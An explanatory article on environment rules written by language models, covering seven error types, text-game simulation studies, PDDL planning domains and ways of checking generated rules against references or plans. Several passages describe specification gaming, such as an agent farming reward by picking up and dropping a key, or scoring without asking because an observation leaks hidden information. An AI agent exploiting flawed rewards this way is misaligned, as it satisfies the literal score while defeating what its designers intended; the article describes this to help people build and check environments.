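# Environment rules written by language models, and whether people still need to check them

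## What environment rules are and how they go wrong

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that chooses actions, and an environment is the game, simulator or software world in which it acts and earns a score. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the rules. Most new agents run on language models. They read a description of the situation, write out an action (a move, or a call to a booking system), and read the result. Developers use environments to test agents and to train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a high score.

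Environment rules state which actions an agent may take, what those actions change, what the agent sees, how it scores and when an episode (a single playthrough) ends. People used to write these rules by hand, but language models now often write them because this is cheaper and produces more variety. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd et al., 2024) estimates that building a simulation by hand takes a team of experts weeks or months, while *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2025) reports a cost of about four dollars per model-generated environment. Letting an agent practise in the real world is slow and can be dangerous, as *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) points out, and hand-built simulators cover few situations.

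### The parts of an environment

In a made-up example, a room has a key on the floor and a locked door that leads to a closet with a prize in it. The agent has five actions: take the key, unlock the door, go through the door, take the prize, or wait.

The *state* is the full description of this world at one moment. It records whether the agent is in the closet, whether it holds the key, whether the door is locked, and whether the agent has taken the prize. These four yes-or-no facts have sixteen possible combinations. The state also includes a clock that counts steps.

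The *transition function* takes a state and an action and returns the next state: T(s, a) = s′. Unlocking the door changes it from locked to unlocked if the agent holds the key, and otherwise changes nothing. In a game with dice, the function returns probabilities over next states. A *transition* is one such step, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. Wang and colleagues separate the changes an action causes from those the environment makes by itself. For example, an action turns on a tap, and the environment then fills a cup in the sink with water. In the key room, only the clock changes by itself.

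An *observation* is the part of the state that the agent can see. Here it sees its surroundings, including whether the door is locked, but not the inside of the closet. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, 1 for taking the prize and 0 for anything else. The *ending condition* stops the episode once the agent has the prize or has used twenty steps.

Zhang and colleagues define an environment by just these six parts: states, actions, transition function, reward, observations and ending condition. The definition in Li and colleagues has no separate ending condition but adds a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent's objective is then to maximise the expected value of

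r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Every term in that sum comes from the rules as written. The sum contains no information about what the rules' author intended, so an agent trained on it cannot tell a mistake in the rules from a design decision.

Wang and colleagues also include a prose "context message" that explains the goal and the actions to the agent. The rules then appear in both the program and the message, and the two versions can differ.

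### Three forms, three jobs

A model may write rules in prose, in a restricted description language, or in program code. In prose, the unlocking rule could read: "Unlocking the door requires the key." In PDDL, a language that planning software reads, it becomes a list of conditions and effects:

```
(:action unlock
  :precondition (and (holding key) (locked door))
  :effect (not (locked door)))
```

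And in Python:

```
if action == "unlock" and state["holding_key"]:
    state["door_locked"] = False
```

Rules written in prose are easy to read, but a computer cannot execute them directly and they tend to have gaps. A restricted language has a fixed vocabulary, so software can check the grammar of the rules and search for a winning sequence of actions, but some things are hard to express in it. Ordinary code can express nearly anything, and Zhang and colleagues preferred it partly because it makes running scores and continuous quantities easier to represent. Code is also long, and their 36 published environments average about 470 lines each.

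Their system uses all three forms in turn. A model expands a theme into a detailed prose description, converts that into a structured file of labels and values, and passes the file to coding agents that write the program. The file can leave out basic rules. The one for a version of Connect Four lists one action, dropping a disk, and one parameter, the column, but omits how a disk falls and what counts as a win. The coding agents fill in those rules from their training, which works because the game is famous.

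For checking, the form of the rules matters less than the model's task, which may be to describe an existing environment, translate rules someone has given it, or invent new ones.

When a model describes existing rules, its description can be checked against a reference, a trusted version of those rules. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of text games and asked it to write down the rules for objects, actions and scoring. The games themselves are the reference. In *Octax* (2025), a model had to work out how old arcade games keep score and when they end, and the reference is a set of functions the developers wrote by hand for the same games. Sometimes the reference is only a set of logs. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a model infers rules from recorded transitions, and a sceptical reviewer, also a model, tests each rule against all of them. A rule counts as supported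 if every recorded transition for its action fits it and at least one clearly exercises it. That standard is demanding, but logs cover only what somebody tried. If nobody in the key-room logs ever tried to unlock the door with empty hands, the rule "unlocking always works" fits every record.

When a model translates a written request into environment rules, the rules can be checked against the request only as far as the request is complete. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) turn plain-language requests into training environments for robots. Their simplified example is a request to make a humanoid walk forward without falling. The resulting rules include a height below which the robot counts as fallen, a 16-second limit and a penalty for drifting sideways. The request specifies none of these, so the model invents much of what it adds to the environment.

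Invented environments have no reference to check their rules against. This is easy to overlook in *EnvScaler* (2026), where a model infers the state, the domain rules and the tools an agent may use from a short description, and a model then turns those rules into code. People can compare the code with the rules, but because a model also invented the rules, even a perfect match doesn't show that the rules are any good.

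### Seven ways to get the key room wrong

The most obvious error is code that does not run. Suppose the program stores the key under the name `holding_key`, but the code for taking the prize uses `has_key`. Python looks up the name only when it reaches that line, and then the program halts with an error message. A test agent that wanders for ten steps and never opens the door will finish without any error. An acceptance test is the automated check that generated rules must pass before an agent uses them. It usually starts with executability, which means that the rules run without crashing. Zhang and colleagues have a simple agent play each environment briefly and discard any environment that crashes or hangs.

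Running the program helps much less with the other six errors, because they all occur in programs that run. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rules can be executable without being faithful, that is, without doing what their author or source intended.

The model may omit a rule, such as the check for the key. The agent then goes straight to the door, unlocks it without the key, takes the prize and scores 1. The run looks successful and efficient, so only someone who knows that the key was supposed to be required will notice the error. An agent trained in this environment learns to ignore keys. Huang and colleagues describe a real case in an environment meant to teach an agent to ask which booking a customer wants to cancel. In the first version, an agent that guessed the right booking without asking could still collect the reward.

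The reverse error is an invented rule. The model might add a rule that the key breaks after one use, because keys do in many games. Winning takes only one use, so a winning run earns the same score whether or not the key breaks, and running the environment won't reveal the error unless someone looks at what the agent is carrying. Repairs can also introduce invented rules. The first fix to the booking environment required a question mark in the agent's clarifying message, though the task had never called for one. A second automated review caught the error.

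Contradictions are harder to see in code than in prose. For example, one sentence of the rules might keep an unlocked door unlocked, while another locks it again at the end of every step. The agent can win under the first rule but can never get through the door under the second. A program will follow only one of them, usually whichever line executes last, so a run gives no sign that the text contained both. Zhang and colleagues print a description of a dream world, rewritten after a human reviewer had asked for more precision, in which every room has between one and three doors. The same description says the episode ends in failure if the agent enters a room with no exits. Code for that ending would run without errors, but the ending would never occur.

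Parts of the rules that look fine separately can also contradict each other. Je-Gal and colleagues found generated environments for a four-legged robot in which the observation measured speed relative to the robot's own body, while the reward was for progress in a fixed direction across the floor. Nothing specified how to convert between the two. Once the robot turns, "forward" in the observation is a different direction from "forward" in the reward.

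If the model puts the key inside the closet, the task is infeasible because no sequence of actions wins. The program still runs, and the agent's failure looks just like a weak agent failing a hard task. One win would prove the task feasible, but even a thousand losses are only weak evidence that it isn't. A program can settle the question by trying everything when there are sixteen states, but that is seldom practical for a simulated shop with a database. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) gives mundane examples from synthetic websites: a form without a submit button, a page the agent cannot reach, and a completion condition that nothing can satisfy.

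A wrong rule for scoring or ending a run leaves the simulated world working but teaches the agent the wrong thing. Suppose the rules pay 1 each time the agent picks up the key, and let the agent drop it again. The agent can then spend all twenty steps picking up and dropping the key and outscore anyone who goes for the prize. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The resulting score does not look wrong by itself, but some simple tests help. For example, an agent that does nothing should normally earn nothing. Yet in one environment that Huang and colleagues examined, an agent that was supposed to issue a permit received 0.2 without making a move, because a record loaded at the start already counted as progress. Rules for ending a run fail in similar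 ways. In another of their cases, the task was to publish exactly one post, so no later post could repair a wrong one. After a wrong post, the simulated user could still keep asking for another try unless the agent's reply contained one of a few words of refusal.

Last, the rules may be wrong about what the agent sees. For example, an agent may be told in its instructions that a locked door will look locked, but the observation reads only "a door", so the agent reasonably concludes that it is open. The program doesn't crash, and the instructions and the observation each seem fine when read alone. The rules can also show the agent too much. In a parcel-scheduling environment that Huang and colleagues inspected, the customer's pickup date was supposed to stay hidden until the agent sent a message. The program revealed it before then, so an agent could do well without learning to ask.

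Software engineers had lists like this long before language models. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* uses an IEEE standard to sort faulty requirements into categories that include incorrect, ambiguous, incomplete and inconsistent. *Building a Requirement Fault Taxonomy*, from a NASA project, lists eighteen types, including omitted requirements and wrong descriptions of inputs and outputs. Ambiguity is not one of the seven errors here because translating a description into code removes it. In the original theme for the dream world, for example, there "might be" a special key. The programmer, whether a person or a model, has to decide whether there is one, and a wrong guess becomes an omitted rule or an invented one.

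### Agreement and intention

Engineers distinguish two ways of checking whether rules are correct. Verification checks whether two versions of the rules agree, and validation checks whether the rules are the ones somebody wanted.

If both versions are runnable code, a program can answer the first question by giving each the same state and action and comparing the results. Ignoring the clock, the key room's transition function needs 16 × 5 = 80 comparisons. A larger world needs a sample, which can miss differences. If one version is prose, a person or a model has to read it first.

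*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes between the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants, the design specification, which is what the designer builds into the system, and the revealed specification, which is what the system does. The paper is about the objectives of machine-learning systems, but the distinction also applies to whole environments. Suppose a designer wants to test whether an agent will fetch a tool before it needs one, and writes, "The agent unlocks the door and takes the prize," forgetting to mention the key. A model translates the sentence exactly and the result passes all 80 comparisons, but the room doesn't test what the designer cared about. A less accurate model that added a check for the key by default would depart from the written specification but produce the room the designer wanted.

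With invented environments, often only the second question applies, and the text may not contain the answer. Eight of the 36 environments that Zhang and colleagues published use deliberately misleading wording. In these, for instance, poison restores health and water takes it away. A careful reader who found that rule in a generated rulebook would mark it as an error. The reader would have to ask whoever ordered the environment to learn that the rule was deliberate, and if a model also chose the theme, there may be nobody to ask.

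## Text games described by GPT-4 and checked by hand

In 2024, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models available, Wang and colleagues had it describe the rules of 31 text games from their source code, and human experts described the rules of the same games. The researchers then measured how much each set of rules helped GPT-4 predict what the games would do next. The two sets scored within a point of each other on the main measure. Wang and colleagues concluded that models can write "good enough game rules", although people had checked every one of GPT-4's rules before the test.

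The games come from *BYTESIZED32* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2023), a collection that largely the same team had published a year earlier. It contains 32 human-written Python games, each about an everyday or school-science task such as washing dishes or boiling water. On average, a game has about 620 lines of code and 200 lines of comments, and an expert needs about thirteen actions to win.

### How GPT-4 and the experts wrote the rules

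The 2024 study used three prompts. For object rules, GPT-4 received the code of one object class at a time, plus a worked example about a stove. It had to state which other classes the object inherits from and what its important properties mean. Some objects also have a "tick" function, which changes them at every time step whatever the agent does. Tick functions make an egg hatch or a pot on the stove heat up, and GPT-4 had to describe these changes too.

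For action rules, GPT-4 received the whole program and no example, and had to describe every action with all its constraints and its effects on the state. One printed rule, for putting an object into a container, requires that the target is a container, the container is open, the agent is holding the object, and the object is movable. For score rules, GPT-4 again received the program, along with a prompt that identified the function that calculates the score, and had to explain how a player wins, loses and earns points.

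GPT-4 never had to guess what a game should do, and it seldom had to work out where to look, because the programmers' comments marked each object's important properties and listed all the actions at the top of the file. The prompts described these comments.

The human experts worked from the same material, the game's description and source code. For each action, they read the function behind it and wrote down the action's purpose and constraints. They did the same for objects, including their default values and how they change over time. Then they played the game to check whether it behaved as they had written. For the score rules, one of the games' original authors read the scoring code, and the appendix mentions no play-test of these rules.

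### The prediction test

Wang and colleagues collected 76,369 transitions by following a winning route through each game and trying every allowed action at each step. For each action verb, they then sampled up to ten transitions that changed the game's state and ten that didn't, which gave a test set of 2,954.

GPT-4 was given the current state as a structured list of objects and their properties, the agent's action, and a context message with model-written rules, human-written rules or no rules. It had to produce the next state, either in full or as a list of changes. It always started from the correct current state, so its errors could not build up. The researchers also separately tested how well it predicted the direct effect of the action, the changes the environment makes by itself, and game progress (the score and whether the game is over or won).

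| What GPT-4 predicted (% correct) | Model-written rules | Human-written rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole step, state changes, full state | 59.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Whole step, state changes, list of changes | 59.5 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Action's effect, state changes, full state | 76.1 | 77.1 | 70.8 |
| Environment's own changes, full state | 44.1 | 38.6 | 24.4 |
| Environment's own changes, list of changes | 49.7 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
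| Game progress | 92.1 | 81.8 | 61.5 |

Wang and colleagues write that they found no obvious difference between the two kinds of rules. That fits the first row of the table but not the last two. When GPT-4 listed the environment's own changes, model-written rules more than doubled its accuracy, while the experts' rules did no better than no rules. On game progress, the model-written rules led by ten points. The weaker GPT-3.5 showed nearly the same gap, at 73.9% with model-written score rules, 63.3% with human ones and 64.2% with none, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

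The paper doesn't explain the gap in environment-driven changes, but vocabulary may be one reason. The worked example in GPT-4's prompt explains properties under their names in the code, such as `tempIncreasePerTick`, and the state that GPT-4 had to update uses code names too. A printed rule in the experts' format instead mentions "a property indicating if it is opened", which the reader has to match to `isOpen`. If vocabulary is the reason, the experts' rules may have been just as correct but harder for a program to use.

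The model-written rules also made GPT-4 less accurate when nothing should have changed by itself and GPT-4 had to write out the full state. It was right 61.9% of the time with model-written rules, 73.8% with human-written ones and 73.0% with none. The model-written rules seem to have led GPT-4 to predict changes even when none were due. The effect disappeared when GPT-4 only had to list changes.

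### What "good enough" rests on

The appendix covers the check of GPT-4's rules in one sentence: the researchers "manually check all of them to avoid misinformation and offensive content". They do not report how many rules failed, how many they corrected, or whether they rewrote the bad ones themselves or asked GPT-4 to try again. The number of failures would have been the best evidence in the paper on whether models can do this work alone. Without it, the experiment only compares rules that people wrote with rules that people reviewed, and can't show how well rules work when they go straight from a model into an environment.

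Prediction accuracy is also an insensitive measure of whether rules are correct. A complete rulebook raised GPT-4's accuracy on state-changing steps by only five or six points over no rulebook, so a single missing or invented rule would barely change the score. The games rely on common sense, so GPT-4 can often guess, for example, that a closed fridge needs opening. It also made many mistakes that no rulebook could prevent. Its errors were concentrated in properties that need arithmetic or background knowledge, such as temperatures and camera settings. Four of the researchers tried the task on the five games where GPT-4 did worst, using the human-written rules. They got 80% right, compared with 49% for GPT-4 on the same transitions.

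Missing conditions should cause errors mainly on actions that have no effect. If a description of the key room leaves out the check for the key, GPT-4 will predict an unlocked door where the game keeps it locked. On actions that changed nothing, GPT-4 was more accurate with the human-written rules than with its own, by 77.5% to 73.0% when it wrote out the full state, but by only 0.7 points when it listed changes. GPT-4 may have left out some conditions that the experts included, or the difference may be noise. A line-by-line comparison of the two rulebooks would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

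At least one later team chose not to rely on the generated rules. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, used the same dataset to train a small model but chose the expert-written rules "to minimize potential inaccuracies". They do not report finding any inaccuracies, so their choice was a precaution and is not evidence of errors in the generated rules.

### GPT-4 as the author of the games

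In the 2024 study, GPT-4 described games and then acted as the simulator. It can also write the simulator's code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, treats these as separate ways to build a simulated world. In the second, the model only writes the program, and running the program determines what happens.

*BYTESIZED32* had already used GPT-4 to write text games in Python in 2023. For each game, GPT-4 received one complete game as a template and a short specification of the new one. The specification gave the task, the necessary objects and actions, some distractors (irrelevant items that make the task harder) and an outline of the solution. Wang and colleagues used six templates with each of 16 specifications, which produced 96 games.

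The executability test ran sequences of up to three actions and checked for crashes. At first, 28.1% of the games passed. After the researchers sent the error messages back to GPT-4 for up to three rounds of correction, 57.3% did. The share of games that a person could win rose much less, from 30.2% to 37.5%. Error messages help fix crashes, but an unwinnable game doesn't produce one. The test also stopped after three actions, while an expert needs about thirteen to win the human-written games, so most of a game's later rules never ran.

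In one of the unwinnable games, the player has to buy a snack from a vending machine. The room contains a quarter, a dime, a nickel and a penny, 41 cents in all, and the snacks that the test agent tried cost one and two dollars. The vending machine works as it should, but the player can't afford anything. In another game, the player has to put the soil back in a hole before burying the treasure there. In a third, the player can carry water without a container.

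The researchers measured how often the games made physical sense by sampling about a hundred short playthroughs per game and asking GPT-4 whether each was plausible. On average, GPT-4 judged 43% of a game's playthroughs plausible before self-correction and 51% after. About half of that gain came from games that had previously scored zero, often because they crashed. Without the zero scores, the averages were 58% and 62%.

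Two human experts judged 200 of the playthroughs as well, so the researchers could check the automated judge. They reported agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. On physical plausibility, GPT-4 and the experts reached 0.89, which is very high, but the question was narrow. GPT-4 had to consider only the few actions it was shown and ignore everything else the game might allow.

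Agreement fell as the questions became harder to answer from a short piece of text. Kappa was 0.96 for whether a game contained the required objects, 0.75 for the required actions and 0.50 for the required distractors. People found the required distractors in 37.5% of the games, while GPT-4 found them in 18.8%. The researchers had asked GPT-4 each question 31 times and taken the majority answer, which reduces random errors but can't correct a consistent tendency to overlook something.

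Winnability was the hardest to automate, with a kappa of 0.43. GPT-4 played all 96 games and reached a recognised ending in 17, about half as many as a human player could win. In another 16 it said it had finished, but the game's scoring function did not register a win. The tally doesn't show whether GPT-4 was mistaken or the game's win condition was incorrect. GPT-4 reported a bug in 34 games, including the one with the vending machine, where it was right. Because GPT-4 missed so many winnable games, Wang and colleagues used the human count for their headline result.

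Two years later, *ByteSized32Refactored* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with a newer model, GPT-4o, using the same specifications. After self-correction, 82.3% of the games ran without crashing, a large improvement on GPT-4, but only 34% were winnable according to an automated evaluation. When GPT-4o instead built its games on a shared code library, fewer ran but more were winnable (54%), so getting more games to run does not guarantee better games.

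The automated score for physical plausibility is also less reliable than a kappa of 0.89 suggests. *ByteSized32Refactored* reports 32% for GPT-4's games after self-correction, while the 2023 paper reported 51%. The later paper doesn't explain the difference, so comparing this score across papers is risky.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, wrote all of its games too, but the researchers could not score them. When GPT-5 served as the judge, it returned garbled answers that the evaluation software could not read. Some rounds of self-correction ran past the 30-minute limit. The majority vote needed 31 answers per question, but the interface to GPT-5 allowed only eight at a time. Wang and colleagues blame their evaluation software rather than the games.

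### What newer models can simulate

GPT-4's results at describing and writing games are now out of date. Its best score on state-changing steps was 59.9%, which would have made it useless for long episodes. If each step has that chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Wu and colleagues trained an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They showed it worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward predictions that matched the game. Its accuracy on the 2,954 test transitions rose from 7.1% to 63.2%, close to GPT-4's 64.8%. It was strongest at recognising when nothing happens. On steps that change the state, it was right only 33.8% of the time, against 51.6% for GPT-4.

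Larger trained models do far better in other text worlds. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4-turbo got 62.6%, GPT-5 got 67.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 77.0%. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 recorded playthroughs, got 99.9%. Exact matching exaggerates the difference, because a model that hasn't seen the environment's usual wording can describe the right outcome in different words. On a set of simulated science experiments, GPT-5 scored 13.1% without examples and 49.4% with three. It is unlikely to have learned much science from three examples, so the gain probably came mostly from learning the wording.

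The trained simulator also remained accurate over whole episodes. Li and colleagues had agents complete tasks in it, then replayed their actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. In a simulated online shop, the figure was 67%, mainly because the simulator could not predict what a search would return.

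Any rules that a simulator trained this way follows are in its weights, where a person can't read them. The only way to check them is to try actions and compare the results with the real environment. This works for ALFWorld, but not for an invented world, which has no real environment to compare against.

The most recent of these tests covers the software that agents now work in, including terminals, search engines, code repositories and phones. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team asked models to predict 2,170 responses from such systems. Another model compared each prediction with the real response and graded it for accuracy, consistency and three other qualities. The Qwen Team's trained simulator came first with 58.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.4 with 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.8. These scores aren't comparable to GPT-4's 59.9%, since they are grades for much longer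 and messier outputs. The models did worst on search, where none scored above 38.

Even an imperfect simulator can be useful for training. The Qwen Team trained an agent entirely inside simulated versions of OpenClaw, a platform for everyday digital tasks. The agent's score on a separate benchmark of such tasks rose from 65.4 to 69.7.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* still uses written rules, in the prompts that tell the simulator how each kind of system behaves. A model drafts a prompt, the simulator uses it to make predictions on recorded interactions, another model scores the predictions, and the first model revises the draft. After ten rounds, people "audit and approve each final version", which can be 1,100 lines long. The Qwen Team describe that review in one sentence and, like Wang and colleagues in 2024, don't say how much the reviewers changed.

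## Planning rules corrected by people, then by software

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, counted the errors that experts found in rules written by GPT-4. The experts marked 59 errors in the rules for 41 actions, and the appendix prints many of the rules with the experts' marks. Later teams have tried to find such errors without experts.

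### One action and one missing effect

The rules were written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard language for planning problems. A planning task has two files. The domain file holds the general rules: the types of object, the actions, and the predicates, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "the robot is holding this block". The problem file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. A program called a planner reads both files and searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

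Guan and colleagues illustrate the language with Blocksworld, an old test problem in which a robot arm moves blocks around on a table. Their action for putting a block down looks like this, with shorter names:

```
(:action PutDownBlock
  :parameters (?b - block)
  :precondition (holding ?b)
  :effect (and (not (holding ?b))
               (clear ?b)
               (hand-empty)
               (on-table ?b)))
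```

Here `?b` stands for any block. The precondition means that the arm must be holding the block. The effects delete one fact from the state (the one after `not`) and add three. Everything else stays the same:

next state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

If the first effect, `(not (holding ?b))`, is missing, then after the arm puts block A down, the state records that A is on the table, the hand is empty, and the arm is still holding A. Holding A and B at once should be impossible, because picking up a block requires an empty hand. But given that goal and the flawed rule, the planner returns a three-step plan: pick up A, put down A, pick up B. VAL, a widely used program for checking plans, also accepts this plan because it uses the same flawed rules.

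Removing `(hand-empty)` instead makes the rules too strict. Once the arm has put a block on the table, it can never pick up another, so the planner fails on tasks such as spreading a pile of three blocks out on the table. Somebody will probably investigate that failure. Rules that are too strict often leave the planner without a plan, which is easier to notice than the extra plans that loose rules allow, because those look like success.

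### How GPT-4 wrote the actions

The 41 actions came from three domains. Household has 22 actions for a one-armed robot that slices fruit, heats food and vacuums carpets. Logistics has six actions for moving packages by truck and plane, and Tyreworld has 13 for changing a flat tyre.

GPT-4 wrote one action at a time. Each prompt contained general instructions, two worked examples from Blocksworld, a description of the domain (including limits such as the single gripper), a description of the action, and a list of the predicates defined so far. The list started empty, so GPT-4 had to invent the predicates. It returned the action's parameters, preconditions and effects, along with any new predicates and a one-sentence explanation of each. The program added the new predicates to the list and moved on to the next action.

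This kept the prompts short enough for the models of 2023, but actions written early could not use predicates that GPT-4 invented later. For example, GPT-4 might write the rule for taking something out of a cabinet before it had a predicate for whether the cabinet was open. The researchers therefore ran the whole process again with the complete list of predicates available from the start.

Many of the Household descriptions also included notes from the user. The notes for slicing specify that the food must be on a cutting board and that the robot already has the knife. GPT-4 was therefore often translating constraints the user had given it, and it still got some of them wrong.

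| Domain | Actions | Parameters, conditions and effects | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | at least 218 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | at least 94 |

Only three of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax errors. That count slightly understates the problem, because simple scripts had already caught the easiest ones, such as two predicates with the same name, and sent them back to GPT-4 without counting them. The other 56 were factual errors, meaning that the PDDL was valid but wrong about the world. For example, planes could land where there was no airport, and the robot could inflate a wheel without a pump. The rule for heating food in a pan didn't require the object used to be a pan, and the rule for mashing food left it both in the blender and not in it.

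Some of the errors were related. GPT-4 misstated when objects can have other things stacked on them, and the experts marked some version of that mistake in at least six Household actions. Logistics and Tyreworld come from planning competitions, so GPT-4's training data may have included correct versions of them. That could explain why GPT-4 made so few errors there, but another possible reason is that Household has more complicated constraints.

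### Dividing the corrections

Guan and colleagues used VAL and the scripts to find syntax errors and left people to find factual errors. Since most users can't read PDDL, the plan was for a model to translate the rules into prose. The user would reply in ordinary language, for instance that food can no longer be picked up after mashing, and GPT-4 would revise the PDDL.

GPT-4 followed corrections well, fixing the 56 factual errors in 59 messages. Of the three extra messages, one repeated a complaint and two dealt with errors GPT-4 had introduced while fixing others. GPT-3.5 could not fix everything and sometimes made the rules worse.

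The researchers then tried the corrected rules on 48 planning tasks. A standard planner, Fast Downward, solved 95% of the Household tasks and all of the Logistics tasks, and its few failures came from goals that GPT-4 had mistranslated. When GPT-4 planned by itself, it solved 15% of the Household tasks and none of the Logistics tasks. This is a strong case for having a model write rules and a planner use them. But experts had already corrected the rules, so the results are weak evidence of how usable GPT-4's first drafts were.

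### Reading the rules in translation

The experiment also did not test the part of the method meant for ordinary users. Graduate students with expertise in PDDL found the errors, and their published marks are on the PDDL itself. Experts can misread formal rules too, but these students were reading the same rules the planner uses. Nobody measured how many of the 56 errors a person would have found from the prose.

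There are reasons to expect fewer. Take the flawed version of PutDownBlock. Using GPT-4-style explanations of the predicates, which the Blocksworld examples supply, its effects would read roughly like this:

- the block is not under any other block
- the robot arm is not holding any block
- the block is on the table

Every line is an accurate translation, but the missing effect is now almost impossible to spot. In PDDL, "the hand is empty" and "the arm is holding A" are separate facts, and both can be true at once unless an effect deletes one of them. In prose, the second line seems to guarantee that the arm has let go.

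An explanation can also describe an effect that does not exist. In Logistics, GPT-4 invented a predicate called `move-packages`, explained it as true if all packages in the truck are moved from one location to another, and made it an effect of driving. A planner ignores names and explanations, so when the truck drives off, the predicate becomes true but no package changes its location. This is harmless here because each package gets its new location when the robot unloads it. But if GPT-4 had made a mistake in the unloading rule, someone reading the explanation would still have read that the packages were moved. The experts did not mark the predicate as an error, and the corrected rule for flying a plane still includes its own version of it.

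Translation could also introduce errors. A model could add "and is no longer holding it" without being asked, because "put down" normally implies it. Guan and colleagues don't report testing the translations for accuracy. Fixed templates would prevent such additions, but the model that wrote the rules would still supply the explanations that fill the templates.

*NL2Plan* (2024), which describes another system for turning short texts into PDDL, argues that explicit rules let a user see how the system has interpreted a task. This is true if the user reads the PDDL itself, but a user who reads a generated translation sees a model's description of that interpretation instead.

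Guan and colleagues suggest that users look at plans as well as the prose, because they did not expect users to catch every error by reading. If the planner finds no plan, the user can propose one, and VAL can find the first step that the rules forbid. If the planner returns a plan that makes no sense, the user can point to the step that looks wrong. Checking the planner's plan seems like a better way to find missing effects than reading the prose. Most people would object to a robot with one gripper holding two blocks, even if they had overlooked the mistake in the rule that allowed it.

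### Checks that need no reference

Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, tried to reduce the work left for a person at the end. GPT-4 received a short goal, such as preparing a pizza, and wrote the domain and a problem together. Software checked for fifteen kinds of inconsistency and sent any it found back to GPT-4 with suggested fixes. Almost two-thirds of the errors were parameters that GPT-4 had given the wrong type or never declared. Finally, the planner Fast Downward tested whether the goal was reachable.

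The software needs no reference because it only compares parts of the generated files with one another. It worked well on easy domains. In five runs each of Logistics, a pizza domain and a ball-carrying domain called Gripper, the goal was always reachable. In Tyreworld, however, the first drafts contained 119 errors on average, and the goal was unreachable in four of five runs.

The flawed PutDownBlock would pass all these checks, because its types and parameters are correct and it makes goals easier to reach. Some of the suggested fixes could also change the task. If no action can bring about a condition in the goal, GPT-4 has the option of deleting the condition "if is not necessary", and it decides for itself whether the condition is necessary. Smirnov and colleagues don't claim to check meaning. They keep a human check as the last stage and estimate that it takes a few minutes, compared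 with hours to write a domain from scratch.

### Exchanging plans with a correct domain

Loose rules are much easier to detect when there is a correct version to compare them against. In *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) started from nine existing domains. They had seven models rewrite the actions one at a time, from a description and a list of permitted predicates. Each new action then went into the otherwise unchanged domain.

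They sorted the results into four classes. A *syntax error* means that the software can't parse the action. A *semantic error* means that the PDDL is valid but doesn't fit the domain, for instance because a predicate has too many arguments. The remaining actions produce either a *different domain* or an *equivalent domain*. To tell these two apart, they used a planner to find, for each of two problems, the 100 shortest plans under the original rules and the 100 shortest under the new ones. They then used VAL to test each set of plans under the other rules.

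The best model, LLaMA-2-70b, produced valid PDDL that fitted the domain 94% of the time, but only 25% of its outputs passed the exchange. For another 44%, the planner found no plans, which anyone would notice without a reference. About 26% produced plans that failed the exchange, so about half of the outputs for which a plan existed were wrong. LLaMA-2 is an old model and the error rate is out of date, but the result shows that the existence of a plan is weak evidence that the output is correct.

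A later version of the test gives a score instead of a verdict:

score = ½ × (share of reference plans that work under the generated rules + share of generated plans that work under the reference)

The two shares measure different mistakes. With the flawed PutDownBlock, every reference plan still works, because in this basic form of PDDL an extra true fact never prevents an action, so the first share is 100%. But the planner will also find plans such as "pick up A, put down A, stack A on B", which fail under the reference because the arm has let go of A. If 60% of the generated plans work under the reference, the score is 80%. A high first share and a low second share therefore suggest that the rules are too loose, and the reverse suggests that they are too strict. Even a perfect score is evidence only about the problems and plans tested.

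### Using plans as feedback

The score comes from *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026), which also used plans to help models correct their rules. Its system generates a whole domain, then sends the model two kinds of feedback.

Plan feedback takes up to ten plans that work under the reference rules and reports any that fail under the generated rules. Landmark feedback uses lists of actions, and every valid plan must include at least one action from each list. In the key room from earlier, taking the key is a landmark. Suppose a model omits the rule that the door needs a key. The correct plan, which takes the key first, still works, so plan feedback finds no problem. But the planner now finds a shorter plan that doesn't include taking the key, and landmark feedback reports it.

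The system either picks one message at random or searches. In a search, it tries several messages, keeps all the revised domains, and continues from the most promising one, judged mainly by how few reference plans it breaks.

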